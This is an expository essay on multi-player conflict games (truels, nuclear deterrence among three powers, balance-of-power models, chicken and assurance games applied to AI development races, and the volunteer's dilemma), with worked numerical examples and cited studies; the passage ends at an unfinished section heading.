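When all three players fire at once, peace is in both cores, even though equilibrium analysis predicts the most deaths under this rule. A and B cannot guarantee their own safety by ganging up on C, because C can shoot one of them at the same moment. When the players take turns, peace is in neither core, because A can shoot C before C fires, and A and B both survive if B holds its fire.

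That pact is weak because, if another round is coming, B does better to shoot A as soon as C is dead. The cores assume that the partners keep their word, whereas coalition-proof equilibrium counts only joint deviations that the partners would have no incentive to break. Bossert and colleagues note that in a simultaneous truel with several rounds, a lone player who breaks the peace faces a duel in the next round, and both duellists die. They therefore find three survivors fairly plausible if the players can talk to one another. The last round lacks this punishment because no duel can follow it.

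### An equilibrium that favours the strongest

The standard analysis of turn-taking truels assumes that a player's choice depends only on who is alive and whose turn it is. If players can also respond to who has just shot at whom, the strongest player can have the best odds.

Suppose A, B and C hit their targets with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and take turns in the order B, C, A. Only a sole survivor gets anything. If three players in a row fire into the air, the game ends and everyone gets 0. In the usual equilibrium, B starts by shooting at C, and A wins 81 per cent of the time, B 17 per cent and C 2 per cent. The game also has another subgame-perfect equilibrium.

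- B fires into the air, and so does C.
- A now has to shoot, since a third shot into the air would leave it with nothing. It aims at B with probability 0.82 and at C with probability 0.18.
- If A aims at C and misses, B and C fire into the air again, and A has to shoot again.
- If A aims at B and misses, B shoots at C with probability 0.45 and otherwise fires into the air, as C then does.
- If B ever shoots at C and misses, C shoots B.

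The probabilities keep A and B indifferent between their options. If A hits C, B shoots first in the duel that follows, and A wins with probability 0.1 × 0.8/0.98, or about 8 per cent. If A hits B, C kills A at once. Aiming at B can help A only if A misses and B then shoots at C, which gives A the first shot at the survivor. B's 0.45 makes A's chance of winning this way the same 8 per cent. A's 0.18 gives B a chance of about 17 per cent whether it waits or shoots at C.

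C clearly prefers to hold its fire. If it shot B on its first turn, it would have a 20 per cent chance of surviving A's reply. By holding its fire it wins 75 per cent of the time, because A usually aims at B and usually hits, and C then has the first shot at A. B's chance of winning stays at 17 per cent, and A's falls from 81 to 8 per cent. The two stronger players cooperate without any agreement by holding their fire, which forces the weakest to start the fight.

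The construction works for this order whenever A hits more than half the time. It also works if C goes before B, provided A is accurate enough, but not if A goes first. If the game ends peacefully only when everybody fires into the air forever, the construction works for any order.

This result has two weak points. C can't count on B's opening restraint, because B gains nothing from it. The result also requires peace to be worth almost nothing. If peace among all three were worth more than about 8 per cent of sole survival, A would fire into the air as well, and C would then do better to shoot B unless peace was worth at least 20 per cent. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that the weakest player must win, but it doesn't predict that the strongest will.

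### Rivals who hit two targets, recover or merge

A truel player hits one rival at a time, and a hit removes that rival for good. A price cut, by contrast, can hurt every other firm in a market. *N-player games of death* (Ильинский, Izmalkov and Savvateev, 2010) suggests that a model in which players can divide a bullet among their opponents may suit some economic conflicts better.

If a perfect shot could hit both rivals at once, the first player would shoot and win. Peace would fail, and so would the equilibrium that favours the strongest player, since C could kill both A and B on its first turn. If splitting the bullet instead gave an independent one-half chance of hitting each rival, the decision to shoot would depend on the payoffs. The shooter would kill both rivals a quarter of the time, kill one and be killed by the other half the time, and miss both a quarter of the time. If missing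 both led back to peace, no player would gain by shooting when u₃ is at least 1/3.

Letting players recover after being shot has a mixed effect on peace. If A shoots B and B will soon return, C gains less from shooting A and may prefer to wait. But B can punish A after returning, so deterrence no longer depends on C alone. The weakest player also gains less from watching the other two fight if the loser comes back.

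Whether the weakest survive depends on how many conflicts have three sides. Archetti (2011), in *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation*, modelled an animal population in which the types that win more contests become more common. With accuracies of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and random turns, the strongest type can hold the population if fewer than about 16 per cent of contests are truels and the rest are duels. The weakest can hold it if more than about 32 per cent are truels. Between those levels, the three types rise and fall in cycles. Under more realistic rules, in which targets can shoot back and bystanders can suffer collateral damage, Archetti found that strong and weak types can persist together.

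A merger can change whether anyone shoots, because it changes the number of players. Three perfect shots hold their fire, but if two of them merge, the two remaining players shoot, while a merger between two of four leaves three players, who hold their fire. A merger can also hurt the players that merge. In the random-order truel with accuracies of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the two weaker players win 70 per cent of the time between them. If they merge into one player with an accuracy of 1, which keeps their combined rate of hits, that player wins 56 per cent of the time, because the strongest now needs to hit one opponent instead of two.

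## Three nuclear powers and the balance of power

In most truels, shooting a rival carries no penalty in itself, and a player has nothing to offer a rival in return for peace. But an attack on a nuclear power invites retaliation, and a threatened state can look for allies or make concessions to one of its attackers. One group of models deals with how a state can deter two nuclear rivals at once. Another formalises the balance of power, the old idea that states combine against any state that threatens to dominate the rest.

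### Whether a third nuclear peer changes the theory

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the United States now expects to face two major nuclear powers, Russia and China. A US–Russian arms treaty expired in February 2026. In 2021, US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, asked whether deterrence theory changes when there are two such rivals.

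Astorino-Courtois (2021), in *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence*, answers no. The threat of loss can influence a state's choices however many states there are. But the structure of the problem does change. Two peers can have only one kind of conflict, while three can have four kinds, which Astorino-Courtois illustrates with a Chinese move against Taiwan:

- The United States and China are in conflict, and Russia has no stake in it.
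- Russia stands by but might join in, so the United States has to deter Russia as well.
- The United States has a separate dispute with Russia at the same time, and must also keep its two rivals from coordinating.
- All three take part in one conflict, for example because Russia supplies China with intelligence.

A planner who treats every crisis as the last kind could provoke the escalation that the plan was supposed to prevent.

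A third peer arguably changes more than this. A state can aim for parity with one rival, but three states can't each match the other two combined. If A has at least as many weapons as B and C together, and B has at least as many as A and C together, C must have none. Astorino-Courtois writes that a state must join a coalition or outbuild both rivals to avoid being the one they deter, and that the attempt would lead to an arms race.

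How much this matters depends on what it takes to deter. If a state only needs enough surviving warheads to do unacceptable damage to any attacker, it doesn't have to match any other state's arsenal. If it also wants to be able to destroy its enemies' missiles, a second enemy gives it more missiles to target. The answer "no" is more convincing for the first strategy than for the second.

### One defender and two challengers

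In *Double deterrence*, Zagare (2023) argues that whether deterring two dissatisfied states requires a new model depends on how those states relate to each other. If they pursue separate disputes, the existing two-player theory applies to each, and whatever deters the challenger that is harder to deter should also deter the other. If they act as one in a tacit alliance, the game again has two players. A new model is needed only for the third case, in which the second challenger acts only if the first has already upset the status quo.

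Zagare's game for this case goes as follows.

1. Challenger 1 makes a demand or leaves the status quo alone.
2. If there is a demand, the defender complies or defies it.
3. If the defender complies, Challenger 2 can make its own demand, which the defender accepts or fights.
4. If the defender defies the demand, Challenger 1 backs down or presses on. If it presses on, Challenger 2 stays out or joins the conflict.

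Zagare distinguishes four types of defender and three types for each of the two challengers, which makes 36 combinations. When all the players know each other's types, one can solve each combination by reasoning backwards from the last move.

In 18 of the 36 combinations, the defender would rather fight than give in to Challenger 1. Deterrence always holds in these, because even the most determined challenger in the model prefers the status quo to a war. In the other 18, the defender would rather give in than fight, and the result depends on Challenger 1. A hesitant challenger would back down if the defender stood firm, so it makes no demand. A determined one would press on, so it makes its demand and the defender gives in. A cautious one presses on only if it expects Challenger 2 to join. Deterrence fails in ten of the 36 combinations, and Challenger 2's readiness to join makes the difference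 in only four of those.

Zagare concludes that the defender should concentrate on whichever challenger would move first, which may be the weaker of the two. When the players are unsure of one another's types, the second challenger matters most if the defender's and the first challenger's threats are both moderately credible. Zagare expects this around the time a rising challenger catches up with the defender.

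The conclusion depends on the assumption that a defender willing to fight one challenger would also fight both, which Zagare says needs more study. If the defender would instead fight Challenger 1 but give in rather than fight both, a determined Challenger 1 gets its way when Challenger 2 is ready to join and is deterred otherwise. A state that has built its forces for one major war is this kind of defender and would have to pay much more attention to the second challenger.

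### A strong state and a small arsenal

Zagare models the players' preferences about winning and losing but not their arsenals. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan 2001), a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, models missile forces based on those of the United States, Russia and China. Two large states have about 5,000 warheads each, and a third has between 300 and about 5,000. One of the large states faces the other two, which don't fight each other.

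In a war, each side minds both the damage it suffers and the damage it fails to inflict. Its cost is

(1 − e^(−r/1000) + L·e^(−d/1000)) / (1 + L),

where r is the number of warheads that hit its airfields, ports and similar targets, and d is the number with which it hits the other side's. L is the weight it puts on harming the other side relative to avoiding harm to itself. Canavan sets L at 0.6. If nobody fires, r and d are both zero and the cost is L/(1 + L), or 0.38. Peace has a cost in this model only because it leaves the rival unharmed.

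Suppose the small state has 300 warheads. If the strong state strikes first, it can hit the small state's bases and ports with about 2,200 warheads, destroying so many missiles that the small state retaliates with fewer than 100 warheads. If the small state strikes first, it fires all 300 and the strong state retaliates with about 3,000. Putting these figures into the formula, with 100 for the small state's retaliation, gives the following costs.

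| What happens | Strong state's cost | Small state's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody strikes | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| The strong state strikes first | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The small state strikes first | 0.18 | 0.87 |

The strong state prefers war to peace, even a war that the other side starts. The small state would much rather have peace, but it expects an attack and considers striking first slightly less bad than waiting, so it pre-empts if it gets the chance.

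Both incentives change as the small arsenal grows. If the strong state were certain to strike first, it would gain by attacking an arsenal of about 1,400 warheads or fewer. If the small state is four times as likely to strike first, that risk restrains the strong state when the small arsenal has 1,000 or 1,400 warheads, but not when it has 300. Once the third arsenal is as large as the other two, a first strike costs the strong state about 0.5, which is worse than peace. The strong state therefore has a reason to attack before the small arsenal grows. Canavan reports that this has been called "killing the viper in its nest".

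These results depend heavily on L. A state that put no weight on harming its rival would have a peace cost of zero and no reason to start a war, though Canavan shows that it would still strike first if it expected an aggressive rival to attack. With L at 0.1, the strong state leaves the 300-warhead state alone because the cost of attacking is 0.097 and the cost of peace is 0.091. Canavan infers from the absence of such attacks that real states are less aggressive than the model assumes, and recommends that the strong state reduce its aims and make this known. The small state gains only 0.03 by pre-empting, which is probably less than the error in any real estimate.

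The third state barely affects the balance between the two large ones, because the model is in effect two two-player games in which one state has to divide its forces. If the strong state's two rivals combined their forces, it would have no reason to attack at any of the force levels Canavan considered. An alliance would thus protect the small state better than its own missiles do. The strong state commits about 45 per cent of its forces against the small one, but the model leaves out the danger this creates for the attacker, because the other large state can't choose to take advantage of it.

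### Threats, counter-threats and a gift of 30 units

Balance-of-power games allow alliances to shift. The main early versions are Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986) and a 1989 book by Ordeshook, Niou and Rose. In the basic game, each state has a share of a fixed total of resources, which measures both its wealth and its strength in war. Every state wants more resources but puts survival first. The side with more resources wins a war and takes what the losers had. A state with more than half of the total could defeat all the others together, so no state will help another get past half.

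A threat is a proposal by a group of states with more than half of the resources to take some from the other states and divide them so that every member of the group gains. A counter-threat is a rival proposal by a threatened state that offers one of the attackers at least as much as the threat did, so that attacker has no reason to stay with its partners.

Ordeshook and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has system stability if no state is in danger of losing its sovereignty. It has resource stability if, in addition, the distribution of resources can change only because some economies grow faster than others.

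Suppose 300 units are split so that A has 120, B has 100 and C has 80. Each state has less than half the total, 150, so any two can defeat the third. A and B threaten to divide C between them. The only division safe for both gives 30 units to A and 50 to B, since any other would put one of them above 150 and able to defeat the other. C can make a counter-threat by proposing to B that they divide A instead. B would again end up with 150, so A can't rely on B.

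C can also save itself by giving 30 of its 80 units to A, which leaves A with 150, B with 100 and C with 50. Without fighting, A has received everything it could have won in the war. It would like more, but B won't join an attack that takes A past half. B and C together have exactly 150, which is enough to hold A off but too little to defeat it.

The same method works for whichever state is under threat. The cheapest solution is to bring the larger attacker up to 150.

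| State under threat | Its gift | A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C | 30 to A | 150, 100, 50 |
| B | 30 to A | 150, 70, 80 |
| A | 50 to B | 70, 150, 80 |

The largest state has to give up the most, because its attackers are smaller and need more to reach half of the total resources. The original distribution is system stable, since every state can survive, but not resource stable, since any of them may have to give up resources.

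Some states can't prevent their own elimination. Suppose four states have 100, 90, 90 and 20 units. Any two of the first three have a majority, and no group needs the fourth to win. The fourth also has too few units to give the largest state the 50 it would need to reach half the total. The others can therefore eliminate it.

Wagner's own rules don't allow gifts, so a victim survives instead by fighting one attacker and letting the other take its resources. If C resists B and gives way to A, B soon has to stop attacking C, because A is about to reach half of all resources. C survives because its attackers can't trust each other over how to divide its resources. Wagner suggests the American–Soviet quarrel over the division of Germany as a possible example. The attackers' mistrust may also explain one of Wagner's more surprising results, that states can become less secure when they are better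 able to make binding agreements. If A and B could commit themselves to a division, C would not survive.

Wagner credits the idea of a gift to both Robert Powell and Emerson Niou. The gift works only if it is complete before the other attacker can respond. If B has time to make its own offer, B and C both do better by joining forces against A.

Wagner finds that systems of two to five states can be stable and that, in one well-defined sense, three is the most stable number. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) presents a later version without outside enforcement. A balance of power secures every state's sovereignty in at least one abstract world, which Niou and Ordeshook compare to the frictionless planes of physics. *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1987) adds geography and shows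 that only particular states can then act as the balancer, as Britain did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

Allies have to agree before they can act. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition whose members vote on whether to retaliate. It compares voting rules by how well they separate real attacks from false alarms.

### When the stronger side can lose

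The larger side always wins in these games. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, drop that assumption. They write about juntas, though they hope that their methods will be useful for wars between states. Attackers with combined strength a defeat defenders with combined strength d with probability

a^α / (a^α + d^α),

where a higher α makes the stronger side more certain to win. The losers drop out. If two players remain and α is above 1, the stronger attacks the weaker, and the last survivor gets everything. In peace, each player's payoff is its share of total power.

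An earlier model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which the stronger side always wins, predicts peace for the 120, 100 and 80 split. The weaker member of any winning pair would be the next victim, so it refuses to join. Once the weaker partner has some chance of winning the second fight, this protection can fail. Polborn and Polborn's formulas give these results for the same split:

- If α is 2, B and C attack A. C has a 27.0 per cent chance of ending up with everything, slightly more than its peacetime share of 26.7 per cent.
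- If α is 3, C no longer wants to attack A, but A and B can agree to attack C. B's chance is 35.0 per cent, compared with a share of 33.3 per cent.
- If α is 4, no pair can agree on an attack, but B attacks A alone. C would have preferred peace. It joins B anyway, because its chance is 24 per cent if it joins and 21 per cent if it stands aside.

No value of α above 1 makes this split stable. Polborn and Polborn find that peace among three requires large differences in power and wars that are neither too random nor too predictable. Wagner's favourable result for three states therefore depends a good deal on the assumption that the outcome of a war is certain.

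Making war costly doesn't necessarily prevent it. Polborn and Polborn point out that costs can keep the last two players from fighting each other, which may make attacking the third more attractive. Similarly, two nuclear states that deter each other have less to fear from joining forces against a third.

### Capability that a state can copy but not give away

The gift that saved C works only with a resource that states can measure, combine with an ally's, and no longer have once they give it away. Territory and money come close to meeting these conditions, but AI capability does not.

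If C gives A a copy of a model, C still has the original. Suppose the copy adds 30 units to A's strength. A then has 150 units out of 330, which is less than half. A reaches half only when the copy adds 60 units, which gives it 180 out of 360. C is then safe without having given up any strength, provided that B doesn't get a copy too. That is hard to ensure, because a model's parameters are difficult to protect from states that want to steal them, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes. A copy is also useful only to a state that has no better model, so a laggard can't appease the leader with its own models and would have to offer chips, electricity or money instead.

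The gift also has to be exactly the right size. If C overestimates what A needs and gives it 35 units, A has 155 and can defeat the other two together. States guessing at one another's AI capability could easily make an error of that size. Even a gift of the right size may not keep the peace for long. If A's 150 units then grow by 20 per cent while B's and C's grow by 10 per cent, A has 180 against their combined 165. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an early lead in AI could speed up further progress in this way, and argues that states would want assurances that their rivals' AI work won't upset the balance of power or undermine their nuclear deterrents.

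Allies may not be able to add their AI capabilities together, because two second-rate AI models don't make a first-rate one. Computing power does add up, but if it decided wars, no coalition could have resisted the United States, which has three-quarters of it. Other states are still independent, so something else must protect them, and nuclear weapons are an obvious candidate.

Sabotage destroys resources instead of transferring them, as conquest does, but it can upset a balance just as well. If A destroyed 60 of C's 80 units, A's 120 would be exactly half of the remaining 240, even though A had gained no units.

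Nuclear deterrence relies on the victim's ability to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would justify a nuclear first strike, and this threshold rises with the damage from retaliation. The paper argues that retaliation would not deter states in a race to artificial general intelligence, because the winner would dominate its rivals in every domain and they could not strike back. That follows only if the winner's AI can also disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Until it can, the rivals can still threaten nuclear retaliation, and they have a reason to launch their weapons before they lose them.

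## Chicken with many players

In chicken, the drivers endanger one another by driving on, whereas in a truel or a war each player attacks a particular rival. A technology race can endanger its participants in much the same way as chicken. One swerve prevents the crash when there are two drivers, but with more drivers the outcome depends on how many have to swerve to prevent it.

### Three rules that are easy to confuse

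Suppose n players each either hold back or race, and the group avoids disaster if at least k of them hold back. Avoiding disaster raises every player's payoff by b, and holding back lowers a player's own payoff by c, which is less than b. In *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, Hovi (1986) uses games of this kind to study public goods, which are benefits that a group can't withhold from any of its members.

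With two players and k equal to one, this is chicken, except that a driver who swerves doesn't care whether the other swerves too. For two drivers, requiring at least one to swerve is the same as allowing at most one to drive on. For five drivers, the first rule requires one driver to swerve and the second requires four. A third possible rule requires all five to swerve.

| Rule | Players who must hold back | Example |
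|---|---|---|
| One is enough | 1 | Any bystander can save a drowning swimmer |
| Room for one racer | n − 1 | A boat with three people needs two rowers |
| Everyone must hold back | n | One lawnmower ruins a quiet Sunday morning |

The economist Jack Hirshleifer generalized the two extremes in 1983. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia where each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the island follows the weakest-link rule, under which everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough. Most economic theory had assumed that contributions add up.

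If each player can only contribute fully or not at all, a best-shot game needs just one player to hold back, while a weakest-link game needs everyone to. If the group can tolerate one racer, the second-lowest contribution decides the outcome. Cornes (2007) studies smoother cases, such as a "weaker-link" good, where low contributions matter most but higher ones also count. These cases have only one equilibrium in which players don't randomise, so some of the uncertainty in the games below comes from their sharp thresholds.

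Hirshleifer expected free-riding, which means enjoying the good while others contribute, to be rarest under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this in experiments where players moved in turn. Taking turns probably helped in the weakest-link case, because the second player could see that a contribution wouldn't be wasted. The result is therefore weaker evidence about players who must choose without seeing one another's choices.

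### How many hold back, and which ones

A player gains by holding back only if exactly k − 1 of the others do so, because otherwise its choice doesn't affect whether the disaster happens. Exactly k players holding back is therefore an equilibrium, because each of them would cause the disaster by racing and none of the racers would gain by stopping. If k is two or more, nobody holding back is also an equilibrium, because one player's restraint would not prevent the disaster.

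If three of five players must hold back, there are ten possible groups of three, and so ten equilibria that avoid disaster. If seven of fourteen must, there are 3,432. Hovi observes that theory can predict how many players will cooperate but not which ones. This matters to the players because a racer gets b and a player who holds back gets only b − c.

Differences in size can determine who gives way. If only one player is large enough to prefer providing the good alone to going without it, that player provides it and the others free-ride. Hovi's example is Saudi Arabia, which for years made most of the cuts in oil production intended to keep prices up. When players are similar in size, the payoffs don't determine which of them should give way.

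A player who holds back also risks doing so for nothing if too few others join. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal compare games with and without a refund for contributors when too few people contribute. In both, it is an equilibrium for exactly enough players to contribute. In a technology race, the counterpart of a refund would be a pause that ends at once, before anyone loses ground, if too few developers join. If the pause needs all n players, joining can never leave a player worse off, since players give something up only if the pause succeeds, and nobody can free-ride on it. If it needs only k players, with k less than n, the refund still removes the risk of holding back for nothing, but each player hopes that enough others will join without it.

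### The scramble to commit first

A player who can commit to racing secures a place among the racers and leaves it to others to hold back. In *Chickens, Whales and Lumpy Goods* (1982), Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward argued that many public-goods problems are games of chicken rather than prisoner's dilemmas, which gives each player a reason to commit to not cooperating before the others can.

Suppose that a whale species survives only if at least three of five whaling nations stop hunting. Once two nations have irrevocably committed to hunting, each of the other three knows that the whales will die out unless it stops, so it stops, and the first two can keep hunting. But if three nations commit at the same moment, the remaining two can't save the whales and have no reason to try, so all five lose the species. If each nation independently commits with probability one quarter, three or more do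 so about 10 per cent of the time, and if the probability is one half, they do so half the time.

The danger is smaller if players can see one another's commitments than if they commit secretly or simultaneously. In *Three Men in a Boat, Two Must Row*, Ward (1990) gives three players repeated chances to commit themselves to not cooperating before the game itself begins. A player who didn't at first want to commit may change its mind after seeing what the others do. Even so, relatively few of these preliminary contests end with two or more players refusing to row. A likely reason is that once one player has visibly refused, the other two know that a second refusal would leave all three stranded.

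In two-player chicken, a driver known never to swerve makes the other more likely to swerve. Ward's earlier article, *The Risks of a Reputation for Toughness* (1987), finds that with more players, such a reputation can make the others less likely to swerve.

In the boat example, suppose each person gains 5 if the boat moves and loses 2 by rowing. B should row only if there is more than a 40 per cent chance that exactly one of A and C will row, since otherwise B's effort makes no difference. If A rows half the time, that chance is 50 per cent whatever C does, so B rows. Now suppose B comes to believe A will refuse to row nine times in ten.

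- If C refuses one time in five, B's chance of making the difference rises to 74 per cent, and B still rows.
- If C refuses four times in five, it falls to 26 per cent, and B gives up.

A player's toughness helps that player only if the others were likely to cooperate anyway. A company or state that makes a point of never slowing down may just convince its rivals that slowing down is useless.

### Room for one racer

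Leaving aside threats and reputations, adding players often does not make disaster more likely when there is room for only one racer, even though there are more players who might race.

Suppose that a lone racer gains V, that two or more racers cause a disaster in which every player loses D, and that everyone otherwise gets 0. The game has n equilibria with a single racer. It also has a mixed equilibrium in which all players race with the same probability p, which is a natural prediction if they are alike and can't agree on who should race.

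Racing instead of holding back changes a player's payoff in two cases. If none of the others races, the player gains V. If exactly one other races, the player turns that rival's win into a disaster and loses D. If two or more others race, the disaster happens anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

V(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = D(n − 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻².

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)ⁿ⁻² and solving for p gives

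p = V / (V + (n − 1)D).

With V = 1 and D = 9, the results are as follows.

| Players | Chance that each races | Chance that anyone races | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0% | 19.0% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 15.0% | 0.80% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 12.8% | 0.69% |
| 14 | 0.8% | 11.2% | 0.61% |
| Unlimited | Near 0 | 10.5% | 0.57% |

Each added player might race, but also makes the others more cautious, and here the caution has the larger effect. The players are still slightly worse off, with the average payoff falling from 0 with two players to about −0.04 with five. Either player in the two-player game can prevent disaster by holding back, but with five players, one who holds back can still suffer from a collision between two others.

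The decline depends on the size of the stakes. If V and D are equal, the chance of disaster rises from 25 per cent with two players to 26.3 per cent with five, and approaches 26.4 per cent as the number of players grows. The decline also depends on the players adjusting to one another. If five players each raced 10 per cent of the time, which is the equilibrium rate for two, the chance of disaster would be 8 per cent.

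With three or more players there is a much worse equilibrium, in which everyone races because nobody can prevent the disaster by stopping alone. This equilibrium is fragile, because a player does better to hold back if it thinks each of the others has even a small chance of doing so. Holding back prevents the disaster if exactly one other player races.

The rule for how many players must show restraint to avoid disaster matters as much as the stakes. When one is enough, disaster becomes more likely in the mixed equilibrium as the group grows, because each player expects someone else to hold back. Under different rules, adding a player can therefore raise the danger in one group and lower it in another of the same size, even if both badly want to avoid disaster.

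### When everyone must hold back

In chicken, a player wants to do the opposite of what the others do. If they are going to race, it should swerve. When everyone must hold back, a player wants to do the same as the others, so the game is no longer chicken. Game theorists call it an assurance game. Brooks takes a two-player version from a textbook, in which avoiding disaster is worth 2 to each player and holding back costs 1:

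| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria without randomising, one in which both players hold back and one in which both race. In a third, each player holds back half the time. Both players prefer the one in which they both hold back, and the textbook suggests that sensible players will find it. Neither can free-ride, because a player who races destroys the benefit it hoped to enjoy. Committing to race wins a game of chicken, but here it makes the other player race too.

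Players still need to trust one another. With these payoffs, a player should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that all the others will. If it treats their choices as independent, it must think each is at least 50 per cent likely to hold back when there is one other player, 84 per cent when there are four others and 95 per cent when there are thirteen. Hovi points out that the good equilibrium is unstable, because one defector, or one player wrongly suspected of wanting to defect, can make everyone stop holding back.

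Brooks objects that even Anarchia doesn't strictly follow the weakest-link rule, because an islander whose neighbour builds no dike can build one around their own land. If two people each own half of a square island, a dike along one owner's coast is twice as long as a side of the square, and a dike around all of that owner's land is three times as long. Full protection without the neighbour's help therefore costs 50% more than the coastal dike, and a nervous islander might well pay that. Whether a shared danger is really a weakest-link problem depends on whether a careful player can protect itself without the others' help. A country might isolate its power grid from a neighbour's badly secured software, but it would have much more trouble isolating itself from an AI system that could defeat any human defence.

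### One unsafe system that could harm everyone

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, would endanger every actor in the race equally, no matter who built it. If a single unsafe system can endanger everyone, then everyone must hold back to avoid the danger, and the race should be an assurance game.

That is roughly right, but it treats disaster as certain once anyone races. Suppose instead that each racer gains 1 from racing and independently has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that lowers everyone's payoff by 9. If nobody else is racing, a player who starts would add 20 percentage points to the risk. Its expected loss of 1.8 would exceed its gain of 1, so it does not race. If one other player is already racing, it would add 16 points, because some of the disasters it might cause would have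 happened anyway. If three others are racing, it would add about 10 points, for an expected loss of 0.92, so it races too.

With two or three players, each holds back whatever the others do. With four, there is a second equilibrium in which all of them race and the chance of disaster is 59 per cent. The game is never chicken, because each additional racer weakens a player's reason to hold back. If racing were worth 2 instead of 1, every player would race whatever the others did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

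Chicken fits better if competition itself creates the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assumes that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, increases various risks because speed leaves less room for caution. If so, a developer with a comfortable lead might proceed carefully, while two developers at nearly the same stage would both cut corners. The danger might then arise only when two or more developers race. The same would be true if the main danger were a war between two states that were each about to build AGI. It would not be true if even an unhurried leader had no reliable way to control its system.

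Under a third set of assumptions, one careful developer could protect everyone, for example by finding a dependable method of making AI safe and publishing it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes AI problems whose outcome a single actor can decide from those that depend on some combination of actors. The three rules may apply to different parts of the same race, with safety research following best-shot and the security of dangerous models following weakest-link. Sandler (2006) shows that the choice of rule can also greatly change which policy makes sense in alliances, counter-terrorism and weapons control.

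The payoffs are as uncertain as the rule. *Against racing to AGI* says the usual case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that this case underrates the dangers of racing and overrates the prize. *The Tragedy of Productivity* also doubts that the winner would take everything, since rivals might succeed soon afterwards or steal the technology. A smaller prize moves the game from a prisoner's dilemma towards an assurance game. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns, that officials might gamble on keeping control rather than fall behind. They could do so even if they thought disaster five times as bad as losing, because certain defeat would then be worse than any risk of disaster below 20 per cent.

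*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the size of a shared disaster doesn't deter anyone once a race is under way. A player suffers the same loss whether it or its rival causes the disaster, so the loss cancels out when the player decides whether to go first. The paper contrasts this with a two-player model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race begins. Mutual restraint is stable in that model if the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

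The cancellation is complete only if a player's own decision doesn't change the total risk. In the example with a 20 per cent risk per racer, a second racer still adds 16 percentage points, so the disaster keeps most of its deterrent effect. A tenth racer adds fewer than 3, so the effect is nearly gone. The argument is more convincing for a race with many players than for the paper's two-player race.

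Experimental evidence also fits assurance better than chicken. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their position in the race and on earlier events in it, while their general attitude to risk predicted little. When the risk to the individual was high, people chose unsafe development less often, and the most successful strategy was to be safe as long as the other side was. A chicken player would instead become more careful on seeing a reckless rival. But the risk in the experiment was private, so each participant could reduce it by being careful. Participants who shared a single risk would have had less reason to be careful once others were not.

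## The volunteer's dilemma and who carries out a threat

When one player's restraint is enough to save everyone, each player hopes that another will show it. Punishment often works the same way. If loud music bothers everyone in a railway carriage, one complaint may stop it, and the other passengers benefit without having to complain. A passenger who might complain if alone may therefore wait for someone else to do it. If they all wait, nobody carries out the threat, even though any of them could.

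Psychologists call this the bystander effect. They began studying it after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which almost 40 neighbours were said to have watched without calling the police. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, notes that later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had an assistant fake a seizure, and people were less likely to report it when more bystanders seemed to be present. But each group contained only one real participant, so the experiment couldn't show whether the victim was less likely to get any help from a larger group, which is what matters for deterrence.

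### Diekmann's game

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied the case in which one player's action is enough to benefit everybody. Each of N players decides, without seeing the others' choices, whether to act at a cost c. If anyone acts, everybody gets a benefit b, which is larger than c. Otherwise, everybody gets 0.

Exactly one player acting is an equilibrium, but identical players can't tell which of them it should be. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each abstains with the same probability q. Acting gives a player b − c for certain. Abstaining gives b unless all N − 1 others abstain too, so it is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. The two are equal when q^(N−1) = c/b, which gives

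q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The probability that all N players abstain is q^N, or

(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

Each player becomes less likely to act as the group grows, and the extra players do not make up for this. A player is willing to randomise only if the others all abstain with probability c/b, however many others there are. The probability that everybody abstains is therefore c/b multiplied by the player's own probability of abstaining. This second factor rises towards 1 as players are added, so total inaction becomes more likely, though its probability never exceeds c/b.

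Diekmann points out that players do very badly in this equilibrium. Each gets an average payoff of b − c, which it could also get by always acting.

### How a violator sees it

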